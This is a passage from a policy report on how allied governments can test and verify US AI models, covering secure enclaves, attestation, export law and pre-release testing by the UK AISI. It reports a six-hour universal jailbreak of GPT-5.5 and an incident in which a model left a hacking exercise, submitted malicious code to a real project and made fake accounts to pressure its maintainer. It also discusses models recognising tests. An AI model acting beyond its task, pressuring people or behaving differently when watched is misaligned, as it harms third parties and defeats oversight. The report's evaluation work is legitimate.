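The exporter's fear that inspection will reveal weaknesses is also stronger for models than for source code. Camouflage that an inspector designed using the drone's model weights might work against every drone that uses the model, including those of US forces. Fixing the weakness could require retraining, which takes longer than correcting a line of code and may create new mistakes. Vetted staff and a guarded building reduce the risk of a leak, but the US government would still have to trust its ally with the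 results.

A centre for inspecting AI models would also have to work faster than the one in Banbury, which aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, because AI developers often release new versions within months. Few buyers have as much bargaining power as Britain had with Huawei, which accepted permanent inspection because it wanted to stay in an important market. A single ministry buying API access probably could not persuade a leading US developer to build such a centre. Several allied governments might succeed together, although the developer would have to check the export rules for each inspector's nationality.

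Even then, the inspectors could examine one copy of the model in a guarded building, but the ministry's questions would go to another copy in the developer's data centre, a problem the army does not have. To confirm that the two copies match, the ministry would need evidence from the data centre's hardware.

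## Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read. A seller can load a model's weights into it and a buyer can load secret tests, without either seeing what the other has loaded. The enclave releases only the results they have agreed to share. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running, and this statement can include a hash of the weights. If the developer's data centre sent an attestation with every answer, the ministry in Example A could check that it was using the same model its inspectors had examined.

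Buyers, like sellers, have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An enemy could also learn from the army's test images which vehicles the army expects to fight and where, and the ministry's case files contain private details about citizens. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements for outside testing were particularly bad at protecting the testers' privacy.

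### From measurement to signed result

Suppose the ministry wants to run 3,000 private case files through the developer's model. The two sides first agree on the software: an operating system, a program that runs the model, a program that marks the answers, and a rule about what may leave the enclave. They also work out in advance the hash each piece should have. The ministry can work out the hashes itself if it can compile the public source code into a file identical to the one being used, which Huawei's inspectors in Banbury struggled for years to do. Otherwise the hash shows only that the software has not changed, not what it does.

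When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing control to that layer. The processor then signs the list of hashes with a private key that it derives from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The signed report includes a random number that the ministry has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report. It also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started.

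The ministry and the developer each compare the reported hashes with the expected ones. If any hash differs, they send nothing. If all the hashes match, each side sends its files encrypted so that only this enclave can open them, or releases the keys to files it has already delivered. The data centre's staff can store and move the files but can't read them.

The enclave now decrypts the weights and the case files, runs the tests and marks the answers. While the enclave runs, the processor encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The enclave then signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the tests and the marking program, and sends the signed result to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

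*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the signed result in a public log. A second enclave would then serve the model to customers, but only after checking that the hash of its weights matches the one in the log. This enclave would sign every answer, so the ministry could later prove which model had produced a bad case summary.

The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, so the developer may not want the ministry to read it. But if the ministry approves code it hasn't read, that code might copy the ministry's case files into the outgoing results. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of the code, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that multiplies two tables of numbers, for example, cannot send a file over the internet. The ministry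 could hide parts of its marking program in the same way.

### What each side still has to trust

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. That is fairly reassuring when one American company tests another's model, but less so for a foreign government. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the largest cloud providers are all US companies, and Washington can give orders to all of them. A buyer that worries mainly about the US government has therefore moved its trust from one American company to several.

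Some of the software in the chip is also secret. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware from source code, so users have to trust the manufacturer about what they contain. Every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it harder to plant a flaw for one buyer. Mistakes in the layers above are probably a bigger everyday danger, since one bug in the operating system could expose both the weights and the tests.

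Schnabl and colleagues point out that the two sides could repeat the test on chips from different makers. An attacker would then have to compromise every machine to fake matching results. But the weights and tests would be on several machines, and an attacker could steal them by compromising only one. Repeating the test therefore suits a buyer who cares most about an honest score, but not a seller who cares most about protecting the weights.

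Attestation doesn't make a test better. If the ministry's case files contain no tax disputes, a signed score doesn't measure how well the model handles them. If a model recognises a test and behaves well only during it, checking the hash won't reveal the later change in behaviour, because the hash stays the same.

### Trials with AI institutes

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a public biology data set for AISI's tests. The run took 28 minutes, but the machines needed only 71 seconds to move the files, compute the answers and return them. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though they were all on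 the same call.

A test with real secrets followed two years later. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud, again using OpenMined's software, PySyft. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the testers could not see the weights, and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

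The Singapore test is the most interesting part for a foreign buyer, because a government body abroad tested an American company's closed model without showing the company the test questions. But the set-up fell short of the full design. Google found it too hard to run the model using only open-source components, so the testers could not inspect or automatically check all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

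Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre and vouched for the enclave. That may be acceptable for keeping benchmark questions out of training data, since cheating would risk a scandal for a slightly better score, but it would be a weak basis for testing with an ally's military secrets. The published trials also ran only prompts, so testers had black-box access with better secrecy. An enclave could in principle let a buyer's program read the model's activations and release only its findings, but the buyer would need to know enough about the model's design to write that program. The design was public in the 2024 trial. OpenMined's software lets a seller provide a mock model with the same interface for the buyer to practise on.

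More trials are likely. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards. Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost. A ministry that wants to retest after every update should therefore agree on the software and contract once and reuse them.

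### Speed and size

Early enclaves could not use the specialised chips that large models depend on. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors, and had to compress Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Running it in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the graphics chip.

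Nvidia's recent chips have a protected mode, which it calls confidential computing, that extends the enclave from the main processor to the graphics chips. The best public measurements of its effect on speed come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four chips and about 3 per cent slower on eight.

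Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting messages between chips, while the calculations run at full speed. Standard software sends the graphics chip many small commands, and each takes longer in protected mode. This can make the software 30 to 40 per cent slower until someone tunes it. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower, so a buyer could also reasonably fine-tune a model inside an enclave. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They tested only speed, not whether the protection works.

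The largest models are still a problem because they need several machines. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight has 1,464. A closed model as big as Kimi K3 would need 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight. At half a byte it would need 1,400, leaving only 64 gigabytes for everything else, and the testers would be examining a compressed version that might behave differently. Asad and Grunseid did not measure links between machines, and OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages in a large cluster could reveal something about the model.

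### Products for customers

Developers are starting to use the same hardware for ordinary customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing "private inference", after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published designs. In such a service, a customer's software checks the attestation before sending an encrypted prompt, which only the approved code inside the protected machine can read. Auditors can compare the attested software with public source code and log what ran on which day.

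These products mainly protect the customer's prompts. The attestation would help the ministry verify what it is using only if it also covered the weights and the developer announced each new hash. The developer could do both without revealing the weights.

The label "private" doesn't guarantee that prompts stay secret. Miller describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards the reseller OpenRouter cut off three providers, apparently including one that sells only enclave-based services. Prompts can also leak from the software around the chips, so this doesn't show that anyone broke the chips themselves, but a buyer still has to check the whole path its data takes.

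Another product is for customers who run the machines themselves. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a format from the company OPAQUE in which a seller records the conditions for unlocking a model. The customer's machine gets the key only if its attestation meets those conditions. The public demonstration used made-up attestation data instead of signatures from real chips, so it tested the format but not the security.

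The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the customer can keep its records on its own machines while the seller controls which software may use the weights. The seller can also let permissions expire, which is useful if a security flaw turns up. But the ministry could then have the weights on its own premises and still lose the use of the model if the seller, or the seller's government, stopped renewing the key. The army should refuse such terms for its drones, which must work when an enemy has jammed their links.

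A protected chip in the drone could also sign a hash of the weights it had loaded. The army could then confirm that a locked drone contained the model its experts had examined at the supplier's premises, while the weights stayed hidden.

### Limits on what leaves

A seller may worry that a buyer's test program will smuggle out the weights. One defence is to make the exit very narrow. Suppose the weights take up 10^12 bytes and the enclave can send out no more than 1,000 bytes a second. Copying them would take

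10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 10^9 seconds,

or about 32 years. At a billion bytes a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it would take less than 17 minutes.

The limit has to cover all the machines together. If 100 enclaves held the model and each had its own allowance, they could send out the whole file in about four months. A rate limit also works only for big secrets. A drone's target-recognition model might be 50 million bytes, which would leak in 14 hours. A paint pattern that hides a tank from the model could be small enough to leak in minutes. The key to the encrypted weights may be only 32 bytes, so if the buyer already has the encrypted file, a rate limit won't protect the seller from a program that leaks the key.

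This limit also doesn't prevent distillation. At 1,000 bytes a second, a model can send out roughly 14 million words of English a day, which is a lot of material for training a cheaper copy. The seller could allow much less. Marking the model's answers to 3,000 case files as right or wrong takes 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. But the ministry would then see how often the model failed but not what went wrong. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff received and judged the model's answers themselves. A sensible compromise would be to release all the scores and a fixed number of failed answers.

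Limiting how fast data can leave the enclave also affects white-box tests. If one layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, sending out that layer's activations for a single token would take 16 seconds at 1,000 bytes per second. The buyer would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only its conclusions, so it would need to decide what to look for before the test began.

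### Who should have the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical possession of the machines defeated leading enclaves, whose memory encryption was supposed to protect data even from someone who could open the computer. Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider could not recover the data by inspecting the memory is therefore too strong when a skilled opponent has the hardware. An attacker who extracts the chip's signing secrets may also be able to produce false attestations, leaving the other side unable to tell a real enclave from a fake one.

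The weights are most at risk when the buyer hosts the enclave. A government buyer has laboratories, time and legal control of the building, and a single successful extraction would give it a permanent copy. A seller might accept buyer hosting for an older model whose weights have lost much of their value, but it has good reason to refuse for its newest model.

If the seller hosts the enclave, a physical attack would reveal only the buyer's tests to it, because it already has the weights. Seller hosting suits the ministry, which can replace real case files with equally difficult invented ones. It suits the army less, because images of its own vehicles and expected battlefields might interest US intelligence as well as the seller. The host can also switch off the enclave, as Trask and colleagues note. A seller who expected a bad result could stop the test and blame a fault, so the two sides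 should record the start of each test in a log that both can read.

A data centre in a third state would keep the machine away from both sides. The Polish army and its American supplier might choose Switzerland, for instance, and each post guards at the machine. Neither could easily open it alone, but both would have to trust the Swiss authorities, and the weights would still have to leave the United States. This seems worth the trouble only when both the model and the tests are very sensitive.

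### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

Cryptographic proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It later supplies an answer together with a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the question asked. The ministry can check the proof on its own computers without seeing the weights. Stealing a chip's signing secrets would not help anyone fake such a proof.

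These proofs cover less than an enclave does. The developer normally has to see the question to compute the answer, so the ministry's tests would not stay secret. If the ministry wants assurance about the whole service, the proof also has to cover any hidden instructions and filters around the model. The proof shows which model ran but does not show whether that model is any good.

The main problem with this kind of proof is computing time. Schnabl and colleagues described it in 2025 as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. Research continues, but these proofs are still far from matching a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the answer, an answer that took 10 seconds would need almost three hours to prove.

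The ministry could receive the answers first, then pick a few at random and ask for proofs of only those. If a dishonest provider uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, the chance that k random checks miss every substitution is 0.95^k, which falls below 5 per cent when k reaches 59. At three hours each, 59 proofs would take about a week on one machine. A monthly check like this is conceivable for an important service, as long as the provider has to save the records for every answer before it learns which ones the ministry will check. For a large test whose questions must stay secret, an enclave is the better choice today.

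### Do encrypted weights count as an export?

Both sets of US export rules exclude some encrypted transfers. The Commerce Department's exclusion is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. It covers sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software secured with end-to-end encryption that meets a US government standard or is at least as effective. The sender must not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. End-to-end means the data stay encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt them.

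The arms rules, ITAR, set similar conditions in *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, which eCFR publishes online and updates continuously. Encryption outside the government standard must have a strength of at least 128 bits, and the sender must not send the data to or from any country on a prohibited list. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with permission to receive the data. A supplier could therefore store encrypted weights for a drone's AI model in a London data centre without this counting as an export, provided that only the supplier could unlock them.

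Running the model is harder to fit within the exclusions, which cover sending, taking and storing. A processor must decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Under the ITAR, using a key or password to "cause technical data outside of the United States to be in unencrypted form" is a release. When the State Department introduced this wording in 2019, it explained that the rule applies even if an American does the decrypting. On a plain reading, an enclave in London that decrypts the drone's weights causes a release, even though no foreigner can see them.

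The supplier could answer that it is sending the weights to itself, that the enclave is its own security boundary, and that no foreign person ever gets the data in readable form. The department also said in 2019 that an existing exemption lets most Americans release technical data to themselves abroad. But the department had in mind people such as employees who open company files on a foreign trip, while the supplier would be decrypting the weights so that a foreign army could test them.

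Another part of the 2019 rule suggests the opposite. Companies had asked the State Department to allow services that briefly decrypt data in transit, for example to scan for viruses. The department refused and required data to stay encrypted whenever it is outside an authorised security boundary. It is unclear whether an enclave in someone else's building can be such a boundary. Neither regulation mentions enclaves, and neither department appears to have ruled publicly on the question.

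The uncertainty matters less under the Commerce Department's rules. If the exclusion did not apply, sending the ministry's general-purpose model to an enclave abroad would be an ordinary export, which probably needs no licence for an allied civilian ministry. The uncertainty would matter if Commerce again listed model weights or sent another is-informed letter. Even then, an enclave might not help, because testing a model involves using it, and the June 2026 order treated a foreigner's use of a remote model as a release.

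Keeping the enclave in the United States avoids the export question about the weights, but others remain. The drone's test results might count as technical data, and an American engineer who helped the army set up the test might be providing a defence service. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that US rules cover even foreign items that are only passing through the country, so the army's own files would come under them too. The State Department doesn't require foreign companies to get permission to store foreign technical data in the United States if it stays encrypted throughout, but the enclave would have to decrypt the army's files to use them.

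The AUKUS exemption may already allow the supplier to send the weights to the British army, so the enclave would mainly protect trade secrets. The Polish army would need a licence unless the State Department accepted the supplier's argument. It could still propose an enclave in its licence application, with a fixed list of results that may leave the enclave. An official judging the risk of diversion may find locked weights easier to approve than a readable file.

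## Structured access for allied governments' testers

Only a few government testers have used enclaves so far. Most reach a developer's model over the internet, under an agreement about what they may do with it. This is a form of structured access, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system instead of open distribution. The developer restricts how people use the system and stops them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. Shevlane thinks this works best when the model stays in the cloud.

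Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of wide circulation while letting people use the safe ones. Government testers need an exception because they want to measure the dangerous abilities. The developer lets a public institute use a new model before release, often with the safeguards off, but keeps the weights. The main example is AISI, which Britain set up in 2023. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models.

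### What AISI found in two models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test of how well the model could hack. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

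These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

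The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access, but AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

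Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A foreign government should conclude that the attack is possible and give less weight to the 30 per cent figure.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and this time also attacked the safeguards meant for public use. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response. But the version it gave AISI was misconfigured, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, as dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

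The testing was valuable to OpenAI because AISI found a serious weakness in six hours of work. It was less useful to a foreign buyer, who learned that the old safeguards had failed but had only OpenAI's assurance that the new ones worked.

### What the agreement has to fix

To prevent this problem, an agreement would have needed to require OpenAI to give AISI a working copy of the final configuration, with enough time to test it. A promise of "access to GPT-5.5" would not have been enough.

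The agreement should also identify the exact version of the model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI noted that its estimates can change considerably between versions of the same model, even without a new release. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally able versions would show a gap that large in favour of the newer one about 18 per cent of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before.

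The version a tester sees may be weeks older than the one on sale. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. A buyer should ask what changed between testing and release and whether anyone repeated the tests.

The two sides must also settle whether the safeguards will be on or off. The ministry in Example A needs results for both settings.

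Depth of access varies too. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, internal security information, early safeguards, and data on the filters they were trying to defeat. That is a lot more than a customer account provides. METR tested Mythos 5.2 using an API and some information from Anthropic. It refers readers who want a broader picture to a later assessment, for which it saw much more internal material.

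Testers need enough computing power as well as enough days. AISI stopped each attempt on its simulated networks at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost at most $4,000, and ten attempts at most $40,000. That is a modest cost for a government, so a developer's usage limit is more likely to restrict testing than the price is.

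A developer can reasonably ask testers to remove trade secrets from a published report, but it should not be able to soften their conclusion. Both sides should also keep a working jailbreak confidential until it is fixed. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved it. It helps that METR discloses this at the top, but a government institute would do better to let the developer only correct facts and remove secrets, and to mark each deletion.

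AISI has published some results on its website, and others have appeared in system cards, the reports developers release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes AISI's tests on simulated networks alongside Anthropic's own. A system card reaches more readers, but the developer decides how much of the tester's work to include.

Finally, someone has to be responsible when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and with its hacking safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer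 to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm.

AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and tightened its containment and monitoring. Anthropic paused some external hacking tests. An agreement should therefore specify who is responsible for containing the model, who must be told about an accident, and when the developer may suspend access. A long suspension could leave a government using a model that no independent party is testing.

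### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, although comparable US organisations had it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. British officials feared that US companies were becoming protectionist.

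ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also reports that, according to the Cabinet Office, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. On 10 September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, which was three months old. ENISA did not get access to its successor, Mythos 5.1.

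AISI could still examine much of the new model, because Anthropic sold Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. According to the system card, Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and the model's abilities also power a security product for all Enterprise customers. But AISI had no version with fewer safeguards, and it lost the chance to test in the weeks before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards.

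The timing was awkward because AISI had just caught the previous model misbehaving. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. AISI was well placed to check this claim before launch but did not get the chance. In its October study of the incident, AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often produced text saying they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be a response to the test.

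A likely explanation for the missing access emerged two weeks after the first reports. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 had already said that only US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to give international partners access. Nobody involved has confirmed that the White House's request led to this restriction.

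The request also affected models for ordinary customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, as models that AISI would reportedly not receive for testing.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A model that finds new security flaws gives its first users a head start, but AISI is a poor example of that danger because it works for a close ally and had handled similar models before. A US official called the US-first rule "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra must have followed an American one.

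An institute that tests second may not get to test a model before its release. Two consecutive evaluations of 20 business days each, the period in the EU's code of practice, would take eight weeks, and a developer racing competitors is unlikely to hold a finished model that long. The institutes could instead test at the same time, and Washington could ask AISI to report serious flaws to it first.

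### October to December

The White House dropped the request within three weeks after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, dates the news to 11 October and says that US developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI would keep testing models before release. He was "very confident" about the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

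The next big release suggests that the reversal was real. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's testing in the model's system card. AISI must therefore have had some version of the model before launch. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends, so AISI tested more than the model's hacking ability.

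On 1 December AISI also published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It had built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, to answer the objection that its earlier ones were too easy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had passed a review, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model got through it in all 12 runs with its hacking safeguards off. That result puts the true success rate above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

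By early December, AISI had tested the strongest public models from both companies. It could do so because the US government changed its position, and no published rule prevents the government from restoring the old one.

### Would compulsory testing help?

Soon after the Mythos 5.1 episode, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and said it was "unserious" for Britain to rely on AISI for more than another two years. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

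The White House request supported McBride's forecast within weeks, but the reversal that followed was evidence against it. The forecast covers two years, so it is too early to call it wrong. Narayan's caution suggests that the British government takes the risk seriously.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. On this view the US also lost out, because an outside team with more resources might have found flaws that CAISI missed. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak supports this view. Anthropic has also changed its defences after government tests. The chance to find more flaws is probably an ally's best argument for access, since a developer that excludes good testers leaves more flaws for attackers to find.

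Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Britain could pass such a law for models on sale there. It would help if a developer refused access, but much less if the US government did. The EU has the same problem with its AI Act.

If AISI could compel developers to cooperate, it might also lose some of the cooperation it has now, since developers are warier of regulators. A government could instead use its power as a customer. The ministry could write into its contract that it will not move to a new version until AISI, or another institute that both sides accept, has tested it. A single ministry may be too small to insist on this, but a government whose ministries buy together might be able to.

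### Using another country's results

Most importing states have no institute that could repeat AISI's work, so they have to decide how far to trust tests done by others. Britain and the US set a precedent in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum to develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. Later that year their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the memorandum gave neither government a right of access to a company's model, so it was no obstacle to the White House request of September 2026.

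In November 2024, ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Members can agree on testing methods, which makes one country's results easier for another to interpret, but they can't promise each other access to models that companies own.

CAISI is in the best position to get early access, and Stan notes that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the US. A foreign ministry should still read CAISI's conclusions with some care, because its parent, the Commerce Department, also controls exports and has an interest in American products selling well abroad. That is a reason to want the method and data along with the verdict, though it is not evidence of bias in any particular test.

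A second government can do little with a score alone. It also needs the version tested, the safeguard settings, the number of attempts, the token limit and, ideally, the transcripts. AISI may be unable to share all of this, because it needs the developer's consent to pass on the developer's confidential information and may also need a licence for material that falls under US export controls. The agreement with the developer should therefore name the governments that may see the full report, because adding them will be harder after a bad result.

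Institutes can share their tests more freely than their findings. If AISI gave Germany's new institute a copy of The Last Ones, the Germans could run it on a model they had obtained themselves rather than trust AISI's result. However, each extra copy raises the risk that the test will leak into training data.

A state with no access can at least examine what the developer publishes. A Norwegian centre did this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and checkable they were. It did not evaluate the models. A ministry can use such a review to see which of the developer's claims lack evidence and decide what to ask the seller.

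### When to accept an ally's result

Other governments can rely more on a test that breaks a model's safeguards than on one that fails to break them. If AISI breaks the safeguards in six hours, every other government knows they can be broken, whatever its own language or laws. The ministry can act on that result without running its own test, as long as it uses the same version of the model. If AISI tries for three weeks and fails, the ministry knows only that one team did not find a way in. It should ask how hard the team tried and expect to do some checking itself.

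A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and judged that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluation awareness affects every tester, and pooling the results of five institutes would not fix the problem if the model recognised all five tests.

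Language is the most obvious gap for the ministry. In an exercise published in 2025, institutes in the network tested two open models in ten languages and found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. The ministry can check its own language with a small test. Suppose AISI reports that a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests in English. The ministry translates 200 such requests and decides to object if six or more get through. If the filter works equally well in the national language, two should get through on average, and the ministry will object wrongly about 2 per cent of the time. If the filter blocks 95 per cent, ten should get through on average, and the ministry will object about 94 per cent of the time.

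The ministry also needs separate tests for national law. A model that applies English tax law correctly may wrongly apply the same rules in a country with different deadlines and exemptions, and an institute that studies hacking has no reason to check for this. The ministry can reasonably rely on AISI to test for attacks and jailbreaks, and focus its own testing on case files, which its staff understand better than any foreign tester.

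The army in Example B can get much less help from allies' testing. Its target-recognition model is a narrow military product that the civilian institutes do not normally test, so it would need results from another army that flies the same drone. That army's trials could supply error rates for terrain the buyer has not reached yet, provided US arms rules allow it to share them. But if it ran those trials in the desert with its own vehicles, the error rates won't apply in a northern forest.

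## Sovereign AI, local hosting and open-weight models

Politicians use the term "sovereign AI" for AI that a state can run, control or replace without another state's permission. A state may seek it to avoid depending on a foreign government for its AI, or on foreign institutes to test it. The term covers three different aims. A state may want to secure a supply that nobody abroad can cut off, to control its data so that its citizens' files never reach a foreign company, or to know how the system behaves.

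Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. If the ministry in Example A keeps a locked American model on its own servers, its case files stay in the country, but it still can't examine the model. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can use that copy for as long as it likes but may never learn how the developer trained it.

| Option for the ministry | Supply | Control of data | Knowledge of behaviour |
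|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | Secure, apart from foreign chips | Good | Potentially the best, if law or contract opens the training records |
| Foreign closed model on local servers | Weak if the seller holds the keys | Good if the servers are isolated | Little more than queries, unless the contract allows more |
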